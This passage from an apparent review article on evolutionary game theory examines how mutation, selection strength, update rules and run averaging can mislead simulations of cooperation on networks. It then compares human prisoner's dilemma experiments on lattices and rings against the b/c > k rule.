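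At r = 2.02, the common check of repeating a simulation on a larger lattice does not reveal the error. Without mutation, every lattice from 50 × 50 to 800 × 800 gave the same wrong result. With mutation, simulations with 40,000 players gave the same result as those with four million.

Mutation worked less well as a remedy in the eight-strategy game with tolerant players. On a 200 × 200 lattice, a mutation rate of one in a million reduced the errors, but the results still differed from those on a 2400 × 2400 lattice. On a 50 × 50 lattice, no mutation rate gave the right answer in one of the two settings tested. Shen and colleagues expect that a larger lattice and a different rate would remove the remaining difference, but they did not run those simulations. The difference may arise because mutants appear one at a time, while a successful mixture may need several strategies close together.

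A mutation rate that works for one game may therefore not work for another. Song and colleagues included mutation in their signalling model to reduce finite-size errors. Their rate of 10<sup>−5</sup> is at the upper end of the range that works for the loner game at r = 4.6 on a lattice of the same size, but it needs to be tested separately for the signalling game. Shen and colleagues recommend repeating each simulation at several mutation rates and lattice sizes.

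Mutation also makes it harder to locate exactly where one outcome replaces another. Szolnoki and Perc left it out because constant mutation keeps every strategy present, so none disappears at a sharp boundary.

*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025) makes a stronger claim for mutation, that it frees the population from temporary traps. The paper simulated cooperators, defectors and two types of punisher on a 1200 × 1200 lattice. The critical fine, the one needed to end the defectors' dominance, depended on how the strategies were arranged at the start. Runs with a mutation rate of one in a million gave the same final shares and critical fines as random starts without mutation, which the paper takes as support for its claim. But the runs with mutation also began from a random mix, so the agreement is weak evidence. A better test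 would add mutation to the starting arrangements that had given different answers.

### When mutation changes the speed

Simulations can also give the wrong answer when they stop too early. Competition between punishers and mild cooperators is especially slow, because the two earn the same once defectors are gone. Helbing and colleagues studied it on a 1600 × 1600 lattice, starting with 60 percent punishers and 40 percent mild cooperators, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Without mutation, patches of each type merged more and more slowly, and in a typical run the shares had barely changed after 10,000 rounds.

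A mutation rate of one in a million changed this completely. On a lattice of 2.56 million players, that rate produces two or three mutants per round. When a defector appeared among mild cooperators, its strategy spread briefly before punishers displaced the defectors and took over.

Helbing and colleagues compare mutation to a catalyst that speeds up the process without affecting the outcome. This fits their full model, in which punishers are usually a large majority by the time the defectors die out, but it fits the 60:40 start less well. If payoffs are equal and players copy at random, each type's chance of taking over equals its initial share, so without mutation mild cooperators would eventually take over in about 40 percent of runs.

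Higher mutation rates change the final result. With r = 3.5 and both the fine and the cost of imposing it at 0.6, punishers prevailed at mutation rates up to about one in a thousand. At about one in a hundred, defectors made up most of the population, because mutation broke up the clusters that protect punishers.

### Rankings that change with selection strength

Correct calculations can give different answers under weak and strong selection. In a pairwise game with two strategies, the strategy that is more common under weak selection remains more common at any selection strength if the population is well-mixed and players learn by comparing payoffs. Wu and colleagues show that this no longer holds with three strategies.

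One of their examples is a public goods game in groups of five with cooperators, defectors and punishers, in a well-mixed population of 100. Contributions of 1 are multiplied by 3, and a punisher pays 0.3 to impose a fine of 1. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors are the most common under moderate selection.

A pairwise game makes the reason easier to see. Wang and Durrett (2018), in a follow-up with the same title as the paper by Wu and colleagues, analysed this version of rock-paper-scissors:

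| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| strategy 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

Strategy 1 beats 2, strategy 2 beats 3, and strategy 3 beats 1. With rare mutation and weak selection, the sum of a strategy's pairwise margins again determines its rank:

- strategy 1: (1 + 3) + (−2 − 4) = −2
- strategy 2: (−3 − 1) + (2 + 1) = −1
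- strategy 3: (4 + 2) + (−1 − 2) = 3

Strategy 3 is therefore the most common, followed by 2 and then 1.

When selection is stronger, the loser of a pairwise contest almost never takes over, so the population can only move around the cycle. How long it stays with one strategy depends on how easily the next one invades. A rare player of strategy 3 earns 4 more than residents who play strategy 1. A rare player of strategy 2 earns 2 more than residents who play strategy 3, and a rare player of strategy 1 earns only 1 more than residents who play strategy 2. The population therefore stays with strategy 2 four times as long as with strategy 1 and twice as long as with strategy 3. The shares of strategies 1, 2 and 3 approach 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, so strategy 2 is now the most common.

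The top two strategies swap places when the selection strength multiplied by the population size is about 2, which means a strength of 0.02 with 100 players. At that strength, a player has a 50.5 percent chance, instead of 50 percent, of copying someone who earned 1 more. So the weak-selection ranking fails while payoffs still have little effect on any single decision.

Wu and colleagues drew payoffs at random to see how often the ranking of strategies changes with the strength of selection. At least one pair of strategies changed places in more than a quarter of three-strategy games and more than half of four-strategy games. Five-strategy games averaged more than one change. They also proved that a ranking can be the same under very weak and very strong selection but different in between, so checking only the two extremes can miss changes.

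These calculations are for well-mixed populations. Wu and colleagues note that on a network, selection strength can change the ranking even with two strategies, and that weak-selection results don't show that a lattice can harm cooperators in the snowdrift game.

### Mutation and the update rule on networks

The mutation rates that correct finite-size errors are usually far too low to affect network reciprocity directly. Higher rates weaken it because neighbours less often share a strategy through common descent. *How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs* works out exact conditions from the probability that two players have inherited the same strategy without any mutation since their common ancestor. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be this probability for players at the two ends of an n-step random walk. Under weak selection and death-birth updating, selection favours cooperators over defectors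 in the donation game if

b/c > (1 − φ<sub>2</sub>)/(φ<sub>1</sub> − φ<sub>3</sub>).

Like the exact formula for any network, this compares a cooperator with players two steps away. On a very large network with no loops and four neighbours per player, the threshold is as follows.

| Mutation rate | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 |
| 1% | 4.08 |
| 10% | 4.82 |
| 50% | 10.1 |

Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017), in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, likewise found in simulations that mutation reduced cooperation on three types of network. With more than two strategies, mutation can instead increase cooperation, for example by keeping a population of reciprocators from drifting into unconditional cooperation.

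The update rule can matter far more than a little mutation. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations on an 81 × 81 lattice. Mutual cooperation paid 1, defecting against a cooperator paid 1.85, and everything else paid 0. All players updated at the same time by copying the best performer among themselves and their eight neighbours, and each player also played against itself. About 32 percent of players cooperated in the long run. Izquierdo and colleagues then changed one assumption at a time:

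| Change to the model | Cooperators |
|---|---|
| players choose at random in 4% of updates | about 15% |
| players choose at random in 5% of updates | about 3% |
| players do not play against themselves | practically none |
| players update one after another | none |
| mutual defection pays 0.1 instead of 0 | practically none |

In the 5 percent case, nearly all the remaining cooperation came from the random choices. But when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 1.3 instead of 1.85, more than half of the players cooperated even with all four changes, including 5 percent random choices. So clustering can be a robust mechanism, even though whether it works at a particular payoff depends on the model's details. A researcher who adds a third strategy to a fragile two-strategy model may wrongly attribute to the new strategy an effect that depends on, for example, all players updating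 at the same time.

### Averages that describe no run

Researchers usually average over many runs to reduce the effects of chance, but the average is misleading if runs end in different ways. If 400 of 500 runs end with no cooperators and the other 100 end with only cooperators, the average level of cooperation is 20 percent, although no run ends near that level.

Error bars may not show how much the runs differ. The standard error of this average, which measures how precisely 500 runs determine it, is only about 0.018, so the result looks exact. The standard deviation between runs is about 0.4, twice the average, which clearly indicates that the runs differ. A histogram of the final shares would show the two outcomes directly.

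Runs can differ in more ways when there are more strategies. If half of the runs end with only loners and half with a mixture of cooperators and defectors, the averages make it look as if all three types coexist. Runs in which the three types cycle can produce the same averages, so a researcher also needs to look at how the shares change within single runs.

### Checks for a result with many strategies

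- **Lattice size and mutation rate:** the result should stay the same over a range of both. Agreement between several small lattices without mutation is not enough.
- **Starting arrangement:** random and prepared starts should lead to the same outcome. If they do not, the stable mixtures should compete across a border.
- **Length of the run:** the shares should have stopped drifting. If two strategies earn the same, the simulation should be repeated with rare mutation.
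- **Selection strength:** the ranking should hold at intermediate strengths as well as at the extremes.
- **Update rule:** the result should hold under at least one other plausible rule, and when players update one at a time.
- **Individual runs:** the researcher should report how many runs ended in each outcome, along with the average.

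## Do human experiments on networks show the same effect?

Only some human experiments show the effect. On rings with fixed neighbours, people kept cooperating when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeded the number of neighbours, k. Several other experiments found no more cooperation with fixed neighbours than with neighbours who changed every round. In most of these, the benefits were too small for the theory to predict a difference, but in the largest experiment they were big enough.

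People are a useful test because a real group contains many strategies at once. Some people nearly always cooperate, some nearly always defect, and many respond to what others do. People may also learn differently from the players in most models, who copy neighbours with higher payoffs. If an experiment finds no network effect, either the mix of strategies or the way people learn could be the reason.

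### Two large experiments without a network effect

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 students on a virtual 13 × 13 lattice. Each player had eight neighbours and chose one action per round to play against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10 cents, and every other payoff was zero. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

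The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with neighbours who changed every round, then 58 with new fixed neighbours. Cooperation began above 50 percent in the first part and levelled off after about 25 rounds. It stayed around 20 percent in the second part, then restarted at 32 percent in the third and soon fell again. Both parts with fixed neighbours ended at roughly the same level as the part with changing neighbours.

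| Number of players who | Fixed neighbours, first part | Changing neighbours | Fixed neighbours, third part |
|---|---|---|---|
| always or mostly cooperated | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| responded to their neighbours | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| always or mostly defected | 41 | 74 | 69 |

"Mostly" here means more than two thirds of the time, whatever the neighbours did.

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports a much larger version with 1,229 high-school students. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and the other 604 played on an irregular network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. The payoffs were again 7, 10 and zero, in units that the researchers converted to euros. Neighbours stayed the same for 51 rounds and then changed every round for another 59.

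On both networks, cooperation with fixed neighbours fell quickly from about 60 to 40 percent, then slowly to about 30 percent. The two curves were almost identical, although simulations had suggested that hubs should help cooperators. Players with many neighbours cooperated about as often as those with few, though there were too few hubs to measure this well. The same three types appeared: a few students cooperated in more than 70 percent of rounds, a sizeable group in fewer than 20 percent, and most fell in between.

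### "Moody" conditional cooperation

Most players in both experiments were moody conditional cooperators. After cooperating, such players are more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours also cooperated, but after defecting they usually defect again, whatever their neighbours did.

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues, 2012) describes this behaviour with two formulas based on the 2010 experiment. A moody player cooperates with probability 0.38 + 0.62x after cooperating and 0.15 − 0.1x after defecting, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round.

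| Neighbours who cooperated | Chance of cooperating after cooperating | Chance of cooperating after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| none | 38% | 15% |
| half | 69% | 10% |
| all | 100% | 5% |

A moody player who has defected tends to exploit cooperative neighbours, unlike a tit-for-tat player. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, count at least five independent experiments that show moody behaviour.

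Moodiness alone can produce the early fall in cooperation. Suppose that every player is moody and that 60 percent cooperate, spread evenly. In the next round, those who cooperated do so again with probability 0.75 and those who defected switch with probability 0.09, so 49 percent cooperate. The share then drops to 38 percent, then to 31 percent, and settles at 21 percent.

### Why the network drops out of the model

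Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 players of the observed types. Cooperators cooperated in 80 percent of rounds, defectors in 20 percent, and moody players followed the two formulas. The average level of cooperation was the same on a lattice, a random network and a scale-free network as in a well-mixed population, and depended only on the proportions of the three types. Their equation for a well-mixed population gives 24 percent cooperation with the proportions from the third part of the 2010 experiment.

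The network loses its influence on cooperation because players don't respond to payoffs. It still affects how much each player earns, but nobody copies a high-earning cooperator or changes type, so clusters of cooperators cannot spread.

The model explains the experiments only if people ignore their neighbours' payoffs, as it assumes. It also cannot predict how people would behave with a larger benefit, since its formulas describe behaviour at one set of payoffs. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to people. In biological populations, payoffs determine who reproduces, so a network can still help cooperators.

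### Stable cooperation on rings

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) reports the opposite result. Players were arranged in a ring and linked to the nearest one, two or three players on each side. A player who cooperated gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received b points. As in the other experiments, players chose one action for all neighbours and saw what each neighbour had earned.

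In the first experiment, 109 participants played in groups of about eight. Each participant had two neighbours, and b/c was 6. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when the computer shuffled positions every round.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online, in groups of about 24, for 15 rounds. It combined three values of b/c (2, 4 and 6) with three numbers of neighbours, k (2, 4 and 6). Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game in the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, and kept falling in the other six. Cooperation in the final round was no higher when b/c equalled k than when b/c was below k. When Rand and colleagues shuffled positions in the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, cooperation declined.

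As the theory predicts, cooperators also clustered when b/c exceeded k, but not when b/c was lower. When b/c exceeded k, cooperators had significantly more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

The evidence covers a narrow range of networks. Two of the three favourable combinations had only two neighbours per player, and none had six. Fifteen rounds is also short, since cooperation in the 2010 lattice experiment took about 25 rounds to level off. The laboratory experiment lasted longer but tested only one combination.

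### Do people copy successful neighbours?

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues studied how people revise their choices. They had 400 students play 25 rounds in 25 groups of 16. Each group was arranged on a 4 × 4 lattice, where every player had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. Cooperation started at about 70 percent and declined, and it did not differ significantly between the 15 groups with fixed neighbours and the 10 with changing ones.

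At first, 62 percent of choices were consistent with copying the most successful player in the neighbourhood, but this overstates how much people imitated. With only two actions, a random choice agrees with imitation half the time, so if 38 percent of choices contradicted imitation, about 76 percent may have been random. By the last round, the estimated share of random choices was about 30 percent. Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who imitated and chose at random in these proportions. The simulated groups cooperated about as much as the real ones, and fixed neighbours made almost no difference.

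Grujić and colleagues had the same problem with chance agreement. In their experiment, more than 70 percent of actions matched those of the best-paid neighbour, but the figure was about the same when they randomly rearranged the players on the lattice and kept each player's sequence of actions. Their data therefore contain no clear sign of imitation.

A more direct test is to hide neighbours' earnings from some players. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) had 144 people play for 50 rounds in groups of 16, again on 4 × 4 lattices. In five groups, players saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, while in the other four they saw only the actions. Players earned 5 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 6 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

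The overall distributions of cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly between the two treatments. But players who could see earnings tended to imitate more successful neighbours, especially when the gap in earnings was larger. Since defectors usually earned more, seeing earnings made players slightly less cooperative. The very small p-value overstates the evidence for this drop, because the analysis treats thousands of decisions from only nine groups as independent.

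Some people imitate success some of the time, so it is too strong to say that people ignore payoffs. But they also experiment far more than players in most models do.

### Do the findings conflict?

To compare the experiments, we need a single measure of how favourable their payoffs are. Rand and colleagues use

Q = (R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S),

which equals b/c in the donation game. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, theory predicts an advantage for cooperators when Q > k. This is the earlier inequality with the structure coefficient σ, solved for k.

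Most of the experimental groups were small, however, which raises the threshold. With N players, the formula for σ in finite populations gives

Q > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours | Q | Q needed | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | declined |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | fell to about 20% |
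| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | fell to 30–40% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | fell to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | stable |

The first three experiments do not conflict with the ring experiments, because their payoffs were below the threshold. Grujić and Lenaerts present their experiment as evidence against the rule, since Q was 5 and each player had only four neighbours. But in a group of 16 players, the threshold is 7. These thresholds assume weak selection and rare mutation, so they are only a rough guide to human behaviour.

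The large lattice is an exception, because its payoffs were well above the threshold, yet cooperation fell to about 30 percent. Payoffs were probably above the threshold in the irregular network too, where players averaged about three neighbours. Rand and colleagues reply that the experiment used only one network of each kind, which gives two independent observations, and that teenagers may experiment more than older players. The order of play is unlikely to explain the result, because the students played with changing neighbours second, when many had already turned to defection, and this should have favoured fixed neighbours in the comparison.

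Experimentation could explain the exception. In the study by Traulsen and colleagues, players whose neighbours had all chosen the same action as them still switched about a quarter of the time. In a model with two strategies, this corresponds to a mutation rate of 50 percent, because half of all random choices leave the action unchanged. At that rate, the threshold on a large network where each player has four neighbours is about 10 instead of 4, well above the 5.7 in the large experiment.

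On the rings, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1 percent of the time when b/c exceeded k, compared with 14.1 percent otherwise. Rand and colleagues calculate that the lower rate of experimentation raises the b/c threshold to 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four, which the ratios in those games still exceeded. But low experimentation may be a result of successful cooperation as well as a cause. So b/c > k is probably not enough to sustain cooperation among people unless they also stick with it when it works.

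Hou, She and colleagues (2025) try to explain both kinds of result with one model in *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration*. Players sometimes imitate others and sometimes try the opposite action for a while, keeping it if they earn more. Short trials favour defection because it raises a player's payoff immediately. Longer trials favour cooperation because neighbours have time to copy it. The threshold then approaches k, and it can fall below k/2 if players experiment less when they earn more.

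The model reproduces general patterns in the experiments, but Hou and colleagues did not fit it to the data. They also say that the experiments by Traulsen's and Rand's groups both satisfied b/c > k, but Traulsen's did not, because b/c was 3 and each player had four neighbours. The b/c > k rule therefore already explains part of the contrast they set out to explain.

### Many strategies, or no imitation?

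Judging by the models, when people on a network fail to cooperate, the cause is probably how they learn rather than the mix of strategies, even though the b/c rule assumes only two. Removing the moody players from the simulations by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues would not bring back a network effect, because players never change type. For example, if 10 percent of players cooperate in 80 percent of rounds and the rest cooperate in 20 percent, the overall level of cooperation is 26 percent on any network.

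The mix of types also has little effect on the level of cooperation. When Grujić and colleagues simulated the third part of their experiment, they got 23 percent cooperation with the observed types and 22 percent with identical moody players. They needed the different types to explain why some people earned much more than others.

Cimini and Sánchez kept a wide range of strategies and changed how players learn. Each of 1,000 players had its own version of the moody rule. When players copied neighbours according to payoffs, the level of cooperation usually depended on the network. Each run usually ended with a single version of the rule, which varied from run to run. Under reinforcement learning, players repeat actions that gave at least the payoff they hoped for and avoid others. When they hoped for a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, about 30 percent cooperated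 on every network, and many versions of the rule coexisted.

Together with earlier results for two strategies, this gives four cases:

| Available strategies | Players copy better-paid neighbours | Players do not copy |
|---|---|---|
| always cooperate and always defect | cooperators can prevail if b/c > k | under best response, defectors take over on any network |
| many moody strategies | cooperation usually depends on the network | under reinforcement learning, about 30% cooperate on every network |

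The network affects cooperation in the left column but not in the right, whichever strategies are available. The last case is less general than it looks, because Cimini and Sánchez used payoffs equivalent to b/c = 3 and players had about ten neighbours, so the simple rule would not predict a network advantage there either. Ezaki and Masuda (2017) covered a range of benefits and numbers of neighbours in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, and found that reinforcement learning approximately reproduces the experiments both with and without a network effect.

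A threshold that rises with k therefore does not prove that people imitate. Dercole and colleagues model forward-looking reciprocators, who produce such a threshold without copying anyone. Hubs help cooperation only slightly in their model, as in the large experiment. Rand and colleagues suggest an even simpler explanation, that people continue to cooperate as long as they don't lose by it. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns b − kc, which is positive exactly when b/c > k, so such people would follow the rule without comparing themselves with anyone.

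The experiments so far cannot separate these explanations, because fixing the neighbours lets cooperators cluster and also lets players reciprocate. Rand and colleagues argue that reciprocity alone is not enough, because cooperation also declined among fixed neighbours when b/c was k or less. But reciprocity could still be the cause at higher b/c. A player who must treat all neighbours alike cannot punish one defector without hurting the other neighbours, so reciprocity may also become harder as k grows.

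A better test would use groups large enough for b/c to be clearly above the threshold, and would independently vary whether neighbours are fixed and whether players can see what their neighbours earn. Hiding the earnings should weaken cooperation among fixed neighbours if it depends on imitation, but should make little difference if it depends on reciprocity or on players' own experience. Grujić and Lenaerts varied the information but kept neighbours fixed in every group, and their groups were too small for the theory to predict a network advantage.
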